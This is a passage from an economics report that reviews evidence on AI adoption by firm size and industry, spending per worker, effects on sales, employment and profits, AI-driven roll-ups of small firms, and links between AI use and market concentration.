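| Largest third | 20.4% | 18.2% | 24.2% |

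The smallest companies gained nothing measurable. Babina and colleagues suggest that large companies benefit more because they collect more data, but the gap between the middle and largest thirds is small, and removing the biggest 5 percent of companies hardly changed the overall result. This looks more like a minimum size for using AI than an advantage that keeps growing with size. The table includes only companies listed on a stock exchange, so the results provide little evidence about a shop or a small accounting practice.

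Industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Across 275 industries, a one-standard-deviation larger increase in AI workers was associated with a rise of about 120 points in the HHI, a measure of market concentration, among listed companies. It was also associated with a rise of 1.4 percentage points in the largest company's share of sales. Both results are only weakly significant after controlling for the industry's initial size and wages. Census data that include private companies showed a larger rise in the HHI between 2012 and 2017. Babina and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these changes, because the industries that invested in it may have differed in other ways.

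Among listed companies, total sales and employment also grew in the industries that invested most, by 17 and 20 percent. This suggests that adopters did not grow only at their rivals' expense. But listed companies could have taken some of that growth from private ones, which these figures leave out. Babina and colleagues found smaller gains in census data that covers both, though over a shorter period.

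The study provides little evidence on whether firms that lagged in adopting AI disappeared. Its main comparison includes only companies with sales and employees in both 2010 and 2018. A version that did not require companies to last the whole period gave similar results for growth, but it did not test whether companies without AI were more likely to close or be bought.

Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, give more direct evidence on companies that did not adopt AI. In a sample of 2,600 listed American companies with patents between 2011 and 2021, they estimate that AI raised productivity by 8.87 percent at adopters, while productivity at other companies fell by 0.7 percent. The gain for adopters conflicts with Babina and colleagues' result, perhaps because companies with patents are better at using new technology. The loss at other companies fits the treadmill's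 prediction, but at less than 1 percent it is too small to drive many of them out of business.

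## 2022 to 2026: which firms use AI

In the 2010s, when firms usually had to build their own AI, the smallest firms in Babina and colleagues' data saw no measurable gains from it. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, any firm has been able to rent a capable model for a monthly fee. Many small firms now use AI, but large firms still use it more.

### Adoption by size and industry

The most detailed American figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, for which the Census Bureau contacts about 200,000 firms every two weeks. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed firms' answers to extra questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. Weighted by number of employees, the share was 32 percent. Among very large firms in information,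 professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used AI.

The share of all U.S. firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to the Census readings in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the latest six readings for each size of firm. The table compares these averages with British rates from an Office for National Statistics survey, as reported in *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

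| Employees | United States, October 2026 | United Kingdom, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 23.3% (1 to 4), 21.1% (5 to 9) | 24.3% |
| 10 to 49 | 22.1% (10 to 19), 23.8% (20 to 49) | 27.2% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% | 35.6% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% | 38.2% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 44.4% |

The two surveys differ in date and method, so comparisons within each column are more informative than comparisons between them. In both countries, the rate changes little up to about 50 employees and then climbs. American firms with one to four workers are slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to 19. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), suggests this may be because young firms are often small and tend to be active users of AI.

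The differences between industries are larger. In early May 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI. The rate was 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and about 14 percent in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). But the farm comparison depends on gaps between competitors, and a shop does not lose customers to a software company. The gaps between competitors are considerable even in the industries that use AI most, where at least half of the very large firms have adopted it, compared with about a third of all firms.

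The gap is wider across the OECD's member countries. An estimated 20 percent of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 52 percent of those with at least 250, according to the OECD's 2026 outlook as summarised in Gibson (2026), *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*. The 20 percent figure includes the large firms, so the rate among firms with 10 to 249 employees must be lower.

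### Why surveys disagree

In some surveys, most firms report using AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 American, British, German and Australian firms between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and 69 percent said their firm used AI. The rate was 78 percent in the United States and 59 percent in Australia, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. The Census Bureau's figure for American firms in the same months was 18 percent.

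Allen attributes most of this difference to sampling. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but employ only 27 percent of workers, while firms with at least 250 make up 0.9 percent and employ 56 percent. The Census sample roughly mirrors the population of firms. Yotzov and colleagues' American data come from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which only 38 percent of firms have fewer than 50 employees. The bank also weights answers by employment, which raises its figure further.

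Weighting explains only part of the difference. Bonney and colleagues' employment-weighted rate is 32 percent, 14 points above the unweighted Census figure but 46 points below 78 percent. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the survey questions and in who answers them.

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to between 17 and 18 percent. Allen reports that it more than doubled among manufacturers, presumably because many used AI in the office but not on the factory floor. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed "Artificial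 Intelligence" in the question to "Super Intelligence or SI". The next two readings were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name has had little visible effect.

Executives may know more about their company's use of AI than the people who answer the Census survey, about a tenth of whom reply that they do not know. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their company is keeping up. Allen considers the Atlanta figure an upper bound on workers' access to AI and the Census figure the best estimate of the share of firms that have adopted it. A third survey, of workers, found that 41 percent used generative AI at work in November 2025 and 12 percent used it daily.

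### How deeply firms use AI

A firm counts as a user in the Census survey even if a single employee asked a chatbot to improve an advertisement. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, not to replace them. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call its use "widespread but shallow" because it appears in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

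More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than 90 percent reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on sales per employee. A firm whose workers produce no more than before has no cost advantage that would let it undercut its rivals, so few adopters could have been earning extra profits from adopting early at that point.

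The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 percent, and executives at larger firms expected more than those at smaller ones. Average gains of this size would put little pressure on laggards, but a few firms could gain far more than the average. The executives also made these forecasts by early 2026, before that year's more capable models were available.

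Some firms go much further and connect a model directly to their own software. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) classed 77 percent of such uses by customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as automation, meaning that the model completes a task with little back-and-forth. The figure was about 50 percent for people using Claude's ordinary chat service. These customers were early adopters of one company's product, so the figures illustrate deep use but don't measure how common it is.

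### How much firms spend per worker

Companies differ far more in AI spending than in AI adoption. In October 2026, the top 1 percent of companies in the United States spent $10,199 per employee on AI, while a typical company spent $16.32, according to the Taiwanese news report *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍* (方, 2026). The data come from Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company that analyses its customers' spending. The gap was already about as wide in an earlier Ramp post, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

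| Monthly AI spending per employee | Earlier figure | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms | $7,449 | $10,199 |
| Top 10% of firms | $611 | $801 |
| Typical firm | $11.38 | $16.32 |

The gap has widened in dollars but narrowed as a ratio, from about 655 times the typical firm's spending to 625 times, because the typical firm's spending grew faster. The news report calls these figures averages, but they can't all be. If the top 1 percent averaged $10,199, they alone would bring the average for the top 10 percent to over $1,000, more than the report gives for that group. TechInformed describes a similar figure from Ramp's summer data as the median for the top 1 percent.

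These heavy spenders are not necessarily large firms, because Ramp ranks companies by spending per employee. Many are technology, finance and professional services companies with venture capital funding, according to 方's article. Ramp's spending figures also include rented computing power, according to TechInformed. A five-person start-up paying $50,000 a month to rent computers for an AI product would spend $10,000 per employee each month, even if its staff used AI little in their own work.

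Ramp's customers also differ from American firms in general. In October, 56.8 percent of them paid for AI, more than twice the Census rate for any use. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's data leave out free tools and AI features in other software, so its rate should be lower than the Census rate if its customers were typical. Ramp's claim that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%" is not true even of its own customers. The FRED Blog also reports that small businesses lag in these data too, although industry matters much more than size.

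The spending figures are better evidence that a small group of firms uses AI far more intensively than the rest. The top one percent of Ramp's more than 70,000 customers, about 700 companies, had roughly tripled their spending per employee since January, according to 方's article. The article also cites an estimate that such heavy users provide about 80 percent of the revenue of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In the earlier post, Ramp put their spending per employee at less than half of a software engineer's typical monthly salary. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that spending across all of Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65 percent in October.

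### What a subscription leaves out

Appel and colleagues found that among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, the most common tasks tended to cost more than the rarer ones. They concluded that a model's ability to do a task, and the value of automating it, mattered more than the price. This suggests that price may not be the main obstacle for small firms. But the data exclude firms that found AI too expensive, so they are better evidence of what limits existing users than of what keeps other firms from using AI.

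Appel and colleagues suggest that another obstacle is giving a model the information it needs. A model can draft a reply to a customer's complaint only if it has the order, the earlier messages and the company's refund policy. In many firms, some of this information is in old software and some is known only to employees, so someone has to collect it first. Larger firms usually have more records to sort out, but the cost per employee is probably higher for small firms.

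Small businesses describe similar problems. entnerd's *OECD Study* reports on a 2026 survey in which 61 percent of small and medium-sized businesses used at least one application with AI in it. The OECD classed 76 percent of these users as "AI novices", who rely on simple tools for isolated tasks, so only about 15 percent of all the businesses surveyed used AI more extensively. Businesses most often named the cost of maintenance (39 percent), lack of time for training (38 percent) and the cost of hardware (37 percent) as obstacles to using more digital technology. Cheaper AI models would do little to reduce any of these obstacles. Nearly half had little or no digital security, which makes it riskier to give an AI system access to customer records.

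Coyle and colleagues tested whether good management helps explain which firms adopt AI. They linked two rounds of a British survey of firms with at least ten employees. They calculated a management score from firms' answers in 2020 about how they set targets, track performance and promote staff. In 2023, 8.6 percent of the firms used AI, compared with 75.1 percent that used cloud computing. Half thought that AI did not apply to their business, and some may have been right.

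Firms that scored 0.1 higher on management in 2020, on a scale from zero to one, were 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to use AI in 2023 than firms of similar size, age, industry and region. The comparison leaves out firms that thought AI irrelevant or had only tested it. About 32 percent of the remaining firms used AI, so the difference is modest. Management was more strongly linked to the use of AI than to the use of cloud computing, robots or specialised software. Using AI in 2023 cannot have caused good management in 2020, but something else, such as a better-educated workforce, could have led to both. The result is similar to Sumner's argument that capable farm managers gain more from new technology.

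Good managers may matter because a firm often has to change how it works before AI pays off. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Anthropic sells Claude and interviewed only its users, so the interviews provide little evidence about firms that tried AI and gave up. A small firm has fewer procedures to change, but its owner may be the only person with time to change them. Small firms can do well when someone else takes on this work. After a Chinese online marketplace built AI tools into the software its sellers already used, the smallest sellers gained most in proportion to their size (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, 2026).

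### Whether the gap is closing

AI use has risen over the past year among American firms of all sizes, but the gap between large firms and the average has not closed. On Willison's six-survey averages, the share of firms with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from about 30 percent early in 2026 to 40.7 percent in October, while the share of all firms rose from 17.9 to 23.3 percent. The large firms' lead over the average grew from about 12 percentage points to 17, but the ratio between the two rates hardly changed, going from about 1.7 to 1.75.

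Small firms later caught up with part of the earlier growth. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Census Bureau found no significant increase in AI use among firms with fewer than 20 employees. The share of all firms using AI then rose by five percentage points between early May and early October. Only 5 percent of firms have 50 or more employees, so nearly all of that increase must have come from firms with fewer than 50.

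Gibson reports that the OECD expects the AI gap to persist to 2030 without targeted support, while smaller firms narrow the gap in cloud computing. Under the OECD's projection, large firms' rate of AI use would still fall relative to the average, from 2.6 times in 2025 to nearly 1.8 times by 2030. But if 90 percent of large firms used AI by then, the average would be about 50 percent, and the gap would have grown from 32 percentage points to 40. Smaller firms could eventually catch up on this measure, because the share of large firms using AI can't exceed 100 percent. Spending per worker has no such limit, and a firm could adopt AI and still fall further behind the heaviest users.

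AI is spreading much faster than the tractor did. The Census rate rose by about seven percentage points in less than 11 months, while the share of farms with a tractor took all of the 1930s to rise by ten. Appel and colleagues make similar comparisons, noting that the personal computer took about 20 years to reach most American homes. But a farmer who bought a tractor committed far more money than a firm that opens a chatbot account. Tractors also supplied much of the power used on farms even when few farms had one, whereas AI still does a small part of the work at most firms that use it. Firms that haven't adopted AI have less time to decide than farmers had, but most of their rivals are probably not as far ahead as the adoption rates suggest.

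## 2023 to 2026: what AI did for adopters and their rivals

By late 2026, researchers could follow some firms for at least two years after the firms began using generative AI. Small online shops in China sold much more, small firms in Denmark hired fewer people, and small American firms that spent heavily on AI grew. These results can be compatible, because a firm can sell more with fewer workers. It is harder to tell how much of each result came from AI and how much from the kind of firm that chose to use it.

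### The same tools for every shop

The best evidence that AI can help small firms comes from the Chinese online marketplace that built AI into its sellers' software. Barwick and colleagues had the platform's records of every shop's AI requests and of its monthly operations and sales from October 2023 to July 2025. Earlier studies often inferred AI use from surveys, patents or job advertisements, which are likely to miss a five-person shop that uses AI to write product descriptions.

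From April 2024, sellers could use the tools to generate and edit images, videos and titles for their listings. In July, the platform added tools that helped them follow its rules, compare themselves with competitors, choose products and suppliers, run promotions and answer customers. Each shop had a free month and then paid 99 yuan (about $14) a month. The platform developed the models itself and combined data from across the marketplace with each shop's own data.

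Barwick and colleagues estimate that adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent among shops with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Orders rose by 47.0 percent, so the average order value grew by only about 3 percent. The smallest shops gained most relative to their size. Adopters posted more product content, changed their listings more often and spent less staff time on each order. The gains were largest for shops whose costs had been highest relative to sales, and in markets where demand was hard to predict.

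In theory, either more or less capable sellers could have gained most from the tools. Capable sellers already have good listings and know the market, so the tools partly duplicate their work, but these sellers may also be better at picking out useful suggestions. On this platform, the tools seem to have helped more by supplying skills that small shops lacked.

The estimate comes from pairing each adopter with a similar shop that did not adopt, and comparing how their sales changed. Suppose both sold 40,000 yuan a month at first, and the adopter later sold 66,000 while its match sold 43,500. The adopter's sales rose by 65 percent, but the method attributes to AI only the 52 percent gap between the two shops' final sales. As Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers*, this assumes that both shops would have grown equally without AI.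 An owner who is about to expand has a good reason to subscribe, and past sales would not reveal the plan. Barwick and colleagues also used instrumental variables to address this problem and got similar results.

The size of the gain is a reason for caution. A shop that sold 40,000 yuan a month would get about 20,600 yuan of extra sales for a 99-yuan subscription. If the tools alone caused this gain, every shop that didn't use them gave up about 200 yuan of sales for each yuan it saved. Some owners may not have known about the tools, but many probably had less to gain than the adopters. Nordqvist adds that higher sales don't necessarily mean higher profit, because a shop also pays for advertising, delivery and returns.

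Randomised trials found smaller effects. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, tested AI in seven customer-facing parts of a large cross-border retail platform over six months in 2023 and 2024. AI was assigned at random, so the results can't be explained by more ambitious users choosing to adopt it. Sales rose by between 0 and 16.3 percent, depending on how much AI added to what the platform already did. If such effects multiply, it would take nearly three tools as good as the best one to match the 51.6 percent estimate for the Chinese sellers. That is possible because those sellers got a whole set of tools, but part of their estimated gain probably reflects which shops signed up.

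Similar tools can also widen the gap between good and bad businesses. Barwick and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Otis and co-authors in which an AI business assistant helped high-performing entrepreneurs and hurt low-performing ones. Both groups received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. An adviser leaves the owner to decide what to do, whereas many of the tools on the Chinese platform did a task for the owner, such as editing a photograph. This difference may explain why the platform's tools helped the smallest shops while the assistant hurt weak entrepreneurs. The study's finding also means that a laggard who hurries to adopt could end up worse off than one who waits.

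According to preliminary findings in *AI Trade and Firm Dynamics*, a British briefing paper, among firms that used AI, smaller ones mainly increased their sales at home, while larger ones increased theirs abroad. A large firm could therefore grow a lot without taking customers from small firms in its own country.

### Profits at large companies

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used annual reports to measure how far 510 companies had gone with AI between 2016 and 2025. Companies must describe their business and its risks in these reports, and the law forbids materially false statements in them. A language model read the paragraphs about AI and scored each company from 1, for no sign of use, to 5, for AI embedded across the business. In 2025, 11 percent of the companies scored 5 and another 10 percent scored 4. Two-thirds of these high-scoring companies were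 in the technology sector.

Yu and colleagues then compared each company's net profit margin (profit as a share of revenue) with its own margin in years when it showed no sign of using AI, adjusting for changes that affected all companies in a given year.

| Stage of AI use | Technology companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | +2.8 points | -1.7 points |
| Pilot projects | +2.7 points | -2.7 points |
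| Used in production | +4.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Deeply integrated | +5.0 points | +12.6 points |

Outside technology, adopters' profit margins follow a J-curve, a dip followed by a larger rise. Companies pay for data systems, training and reorganisation before they see any benefit. For a company with $1 billion in revenue and a 12 percent margin, profit would fall from $120 million to about $93 million during pilot projects, then rise to $246 million after deep integration.

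AI probably didn't double anyone's profit in this way. Only 19 companies outside the technology sector had reached the last stage, and a couple of unusual companies can change the results for such a small group. When Yu and colleagues dropped two companies from a similar analysis of stock market value, the estimate for deep integration shrank by more than 40 percent. The dip is no longer statistically clear after allowing for trends within each sector.

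The scoring may exaggerate the rise in profit. A company scores 5 if its report presents AI as a core part of its strategy and financial performance, and a company having a good year is more likely to write that. Yu and colleagues describe their results as correlations, and they found no link between AI use and revenue per employee, which one would expect to rise if AI were saving labour. Early adopters among large companies may therefore have been more profitable for other reasons.

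McElheran and colleagues found a similar dip in the productivity of American manufacturers between 2017 and 2021. After adopting industrial AI, factories at first had more unfinished goods on hand, bought robots and cut staff. Young firms lost less productivity than older ones. Early adopters that got through the dip later grew faster on average, but judging whether adoption pays also requires counting those that did not get through it. If three of ten adopters with equal sales close and the other seven increase their sales by 10 percent, the survivors look successful, but the ten together sell 23 percent less than before.

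### A smaller workforce or a smaller business

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from the Danish central bank, tracks employment at firms that first used AI in 2023. It combines a national register of every wage payment with data from Denmark's statistics office, which has asked firms about AI every year since 2022. The study estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far the firm later departed from it. Compared with firms that reported no AI use, adopters' employment was 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025.

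The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whose employment was about 15 percent below trend. They hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. Across all adopters, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations, and wages did not change. Larger adopters moved jobs from exposed occupations to others but kept their total staff on trend.

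A firm can fall below its growth trend and still grow. A firm with 50 workers at the end of 2022 that had been growing by 8 percent a year was on track to have 63 three years later. If it ended 15 percent below that, it would have 54. If it had been growing by 4 percent a year, the same shortfall would leave it with about 48 workers instead of 56, so it would have shrunk.

Neither figure shows how much the firm sells. If its sales stayed on trend, sales per worker would be about 18 percent higher than otherwise, a large advantage over its rivals, but if sales also fell 15 percent below trend, the firm would just be smaller. Counting only workers would have missed the consolidation of American farms, because the farms that grew gained land but not workers.

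The Danish results contain hints for and against the idea that AI replaced new staff. Firms cut back most on the jobs that AI can do, as one would expect if it did. But about half of adopters reported that AI was not yet profitable, which would be surprising if it had saved them much labour. Employment also fell below trend in jobs with little exposure to AI, perhaps because some adopters had weaker sales.

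Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. A firm that planned to grow more slowly might have bought AI tools as part of the same plan. The two years used to set each firm's trend also came just after the pandemic, and a firm that hired unusually fast then could later fall below its trend even if AI had no effect. Adopters and other firms stayed close to their trends before 2023, but partly because those years were used to set the trends. The effect on Danish employment as a whole was too small to detect.

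American payment records show the opposite pattern. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked Ramp's data on business spending to employment histories that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They compared adopters with firms that started later but reached similar spending per employee.

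The third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee, an average of $33.67 a month, had 10.2 percent more staff on average over the next two years than they would have had otherwise. The gap was 7 percent after six months, 21 percent after a year and 32 percent after 18 months. The other adopters, which spent an average of $2.78 per employee a month, saw no clear change in staffing. Heavy spenders added entry-level workers fastest, although many people expect AI to replace those workers first.

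These heavy spenders averaged only 27 employees, so firm size cannot explain why they grew while small Danish adopters fell below trend. Nearly two-thirds were in technology, finance or professional services, and the gains were statistically clear only in the information sector, which includes software companies. A software company that can write code more cheaply has a reason to build more products and hire people to sell them. Most Danish adopters were probably closer to the light spenders, whose employment did not rise.

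Funding could also explain some of the American result. About a third of all adopters had venture capital investors, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire staff in the same month, and the growth would then come from the investors' money. Comparing firms with later adopters removes only some of this bias. In three of the 11 months checked before adoption, the heavy spenders' staff numbers already differed from the comparison firms'.

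The heavy spenders' growth is also too small to have displaced many rivals. The 1,664 firms had about 44,000 employees between them before adopting, so a 10 percent gain is around 4,500 jobs. The light spenders employed about 17 times as many people.

In a survey of American companies by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, executives at larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while those at smaller companies expected modest gains. Expectations are weak evidence of what will happen, but these differ from the Danish pattern and are another reason not to assume that it applies elsewhere.

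### Rivals' losses or new demand

The matched comparison on the Chinese platform measures only the gap between adopters and other shops. That gap could be the same whether adopters took sales from those shops or attracted new demand.

| | All growth is new demand | All growth comes from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters' sales | +51.6% | +37.4% |
| Non-adopters' sales | no change | -9.3% |
| Total sales in the market | +10.3% | no change |
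| Measured effect of AI | 51.6% | 51.6% |

Barwick and colleagues therefore compared whole product categories where shoppers and sellers had struggled to find each other before the tools arrived with categories where this had been easier. The more difficult categories had more sales by existing shops, more new shops and more new products. They concluded that AI expanded markets and did not merely move sales from non-adopters to adopters.

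This is good evidence against pure business stealing, but some may still have occurred. Shoppers who spent more in one category may have spent less in another, or less on a competing platform. *AI全面入局618* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, reports that China's online sales of goods rose by only 5.7 percent in the first four months of 2026, compared with over 30 percent a year a decade earlier. If adopters with a fifth of a market growing at 5.7 percent increased their sales by 51.6 percent, the other sellers' combined sales would have to fall by about 6 percent.

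The magazine also describes leading brands pulling ahead with AI during China's June shopping festival while smaller merchants struggled. Beautigo, which makes hair-removal devices, reported that its sales on one platform were 389 percent higher than a year earlier, while small sellers in a trade chat group called their results poor. These are companies' own figures and sellers' impressions from a discount season, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from AI rather than advertising or price cuts. They are also consistent with the main estimate from Barwick and colleagues, which compares small shops with one another, because small shops that use AI could outgrow those that do not while both lose market share to large brands.

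Some of the early advantage may come from the platforms themselves. 辛 (2026) interviewed Chinese merchants for *AI渗透电商全链路,红利还是陷阱?* and reports that those who used AI material in bulk could get extra traffic while platforms were promoting it. This boost is probably temporary, like the treadmill's windfall. Extra clicks also did not always bring higher returns. At Proya, a cosmetics brand, videos edited by AI drew 2.4 times as many clicks as those edited by people, but a click led to a sale only about two-thirds as often, and the return on spending was roughly the same.

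New firms are another sign that a market is growing. On the Chinese platform, more shops opened in the categories where AI helped buyers and sellers find each other, and unlike new farms, they could open without anyone selling them land. But it is too early to conclude that shops will avoid the decline in numbers seen in farming. Barwick and colleagues' data end 16 months after the first tools appeared, and in Teigen's simulation, early profits also attracted newcomers before the number of farms fell.

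### Whether laggards closed

None of these studies establishes whether firms without AI were more likely to close. Kharazian and colleagues include a firm in a given month only if it still has at least five employees and spends at least $5,000 through Ramp, so a firm that shuts drops out of their data instead of counting as having lost all its workers. Yu and colleagues follow companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies whose membership changes over time. These companies are far from the firms most at risk of closing. Acharya and colleagues' estimate of a small productivity loss at non-adopters is suggestive, but their data end in 2021, before the current tools existed.

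Danish records could probably show whether firms without AI closed more often than adopters of similar size, age and industry. A survey identifies firms that were not using AI in 2023, and the wage register would show when a firm stopped paying anyone. The comparison would have to start with the early years, because the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent by 2025. Bonin and colleagues warn that firms still without AI by then are no longer a credible comparison group.

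Even a perfect count of closures would miss some firms that fell behind, because an owner who can't keep up may sell the business to someone who can. The firm may then disappear from a register, or stay on it under new owners, while its clients and most of its staff carry on as before.

### Buying firms to run them with AI

The nearest equivalent of buying a neighbour's farm is the AI roll-up, in which investors buy small service firms and rebuild their work around AI. PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026) describes these buyers as wanting a firm's customer relationships more than its staff or offices. A local accountant's clients often stay for many years, so a buyer can gain them all at once.

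The largest of these buyers is Thrive Holdings, which Joshua Kushner's venture capital firm Thrive Capital set up in 2025. Dina (2026) reports in *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation* that the company owns more than 70 businesses and looks for large markets split among many small firms, such as accounting and IT support. OpenAI holds a stake in it and has placed engineers inside its companies. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Thrive Holdings on $2 Billion Fundraise* (2026), the $2 billion it raised will also pay for a third line of business, the technical and regulatory work needed to get infrastructure approved and built.

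General Catalyst, another American venture capital firm, has led funding rounds for similar buyers. These include Beacon, which buys small software companies (Dina, *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*, 2026), and Aries Global, which buys companies that sell technology to other businesses (Tech.eu, *Aries Global secures $500M to accelerate AI transformation across B2B technology businesses*, 2026).

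| Buyer | What it buys | Reported funding | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrive Holdings, through Current | Accounting firms | Over $3 billion in total for all of Thrive Holdings | Over 50 firms and 2,000 professionals |
| Thrive Holdings, through Shield | IT support companies | $100 million in February 2026 | About 20 companies |
| Crete, also backed by Thrive | Accounting firms | Not reported | Over 30 firms, over $300 million in revenue |
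| Dwelly | British rental agencies | $263 million since February 2026 | Over 15,000 properties |
| Beacon | Small software companies | $225 million in June 2026 | About one purchase a week |
| Aries Global | Business technology companies | $500 million in December 2026 | Not reported |

Roll-ups spread the fixed cost of AI over many firms. A 40-person accounting firm could hardly afford to build its own system for preparing tax returns, but a group can build one and use it in 50 offices. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thrive and OpenAI built such a system for Crete's accountants. The system was designed to learn from accountants' expertise, so a group with more accountants may also improve its software faster.

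The results so far come from the companies themselves. PYMNTS reports that an early version of the tax system prepared 7,000 returns at Crete with 97 percent accuracy and cut preparation time by a third. Dina attributes more than 7,000 returns and 98 percent accuracy to Current, and notes that nobody has audited Thrive's figures or published what counts as an error. Even if these figures are accurate, the saving was small. If each return had previously taken three hours, the system would have saved 7,000 hours, about four people's work for a year.

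Other claims are larger and harder to check. Shield reports resolving help-desk requests 36 times faster but doesn't give the original time. Dwelly says one property manager can now look after more than 300 homes, up from about 100. If that holds across its whole business, it needs around 50 managers for its 15,000 properties instead of 150. None of the buyers has published profits showing whether its firms now earn more than similar independent ones.

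Thrive Holdings' $12 billion valuation reflects what investors expect to happen. Excluding the $2 billion it had just raised, the valuation is about $140 million for each business it owns. By comparison, Crete's figures imply revenue of about $10 million per firm. Thrive's valuation makes sense only if it can buy many more firms, make them far more profitable, or both.

These purchases resemble farm consolidation in that the buyer takes over existing clients without any new demand. But the farmers who bought tractors in Illinois and the Dakotas often enlarged their own farms, whereas Thrive Holdings is a new company with outside money that never competed with the firms it buys. Its purchases turn laggards into adopters. The former owners are also paid, and some stay in charge. Shield takes stakes of 60 to 90 percent and leaves local managers in place, according to SiliconANGLE's *Shield raises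 $100M to acquire more managed service providers* (2026).

AI is not the only reason that accounting firms are merging. *What Grant Thornton's acquisition of CBIZ actually signals* (Britton, 2026) describes a wider wave of private equity buying that also reaches companies far larger than a local practice. The Information's *Inside a TPG-Backed Accounting Firm's Plans for AI and More Acquisitions* gives the example of Smith + Howard, which grew partly by acquiring smaller firms and is now exploring how AI could do some of its basic work. The merging began before the new technology arrived, as it did on the cotton farms of the Mississippi Delta. Many of the small firms that Thrive bought might have sold to someone else if AI had never appeared.

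## 2019 to 2026: AI use and the concentration of industries

When a company buys 50 accounting firms, accounting as a whole becomes concentrated only if a few such buyers end up with much of the industry's sales. Similarly, when a firm grows because it uses AI, the effect on its industry depends on how large the firm already was and what its rivals did in the meantime. Babina and colleagues found that industries that invested more in AI between 2010 and 2018 became more concentrated. After 2019 that link nearly disappeared, although AI was spreading faster.

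### The link fades

In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) compared the two periods using online job advertisements. A company that advertises for people with AI skills is probably using AI or planning to. The AI share of American advertisements rose from 0.48 percent in 2010 to 2.56 percent in 2025. Firooz and colleagues checked whether industries where it rose faster also became more concentrated. They counted only publicly listed companies and controlled for each industry's initial sales, employment and wages. The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in the AI share.

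| | 2010 to 2018 (88 industries) | 2019 to 2025 (86 industries) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest company's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| HHI | +30% | +0.6% |
| Average markup | +5.3% | +4.2% |

The HHI estimate for the earlier period is 0.26 log points, which would raise an index of 1,000 to about 1,300. Babina and colleagues found a much weaker link, with the largest company's share rising by only 1.4 points. Both studies found a positive effect in the early period, but its size is uncertain. The later estimate is close to zero and precise enough to rule out an effect near 30 percent, but not a rise or fall of several percent.

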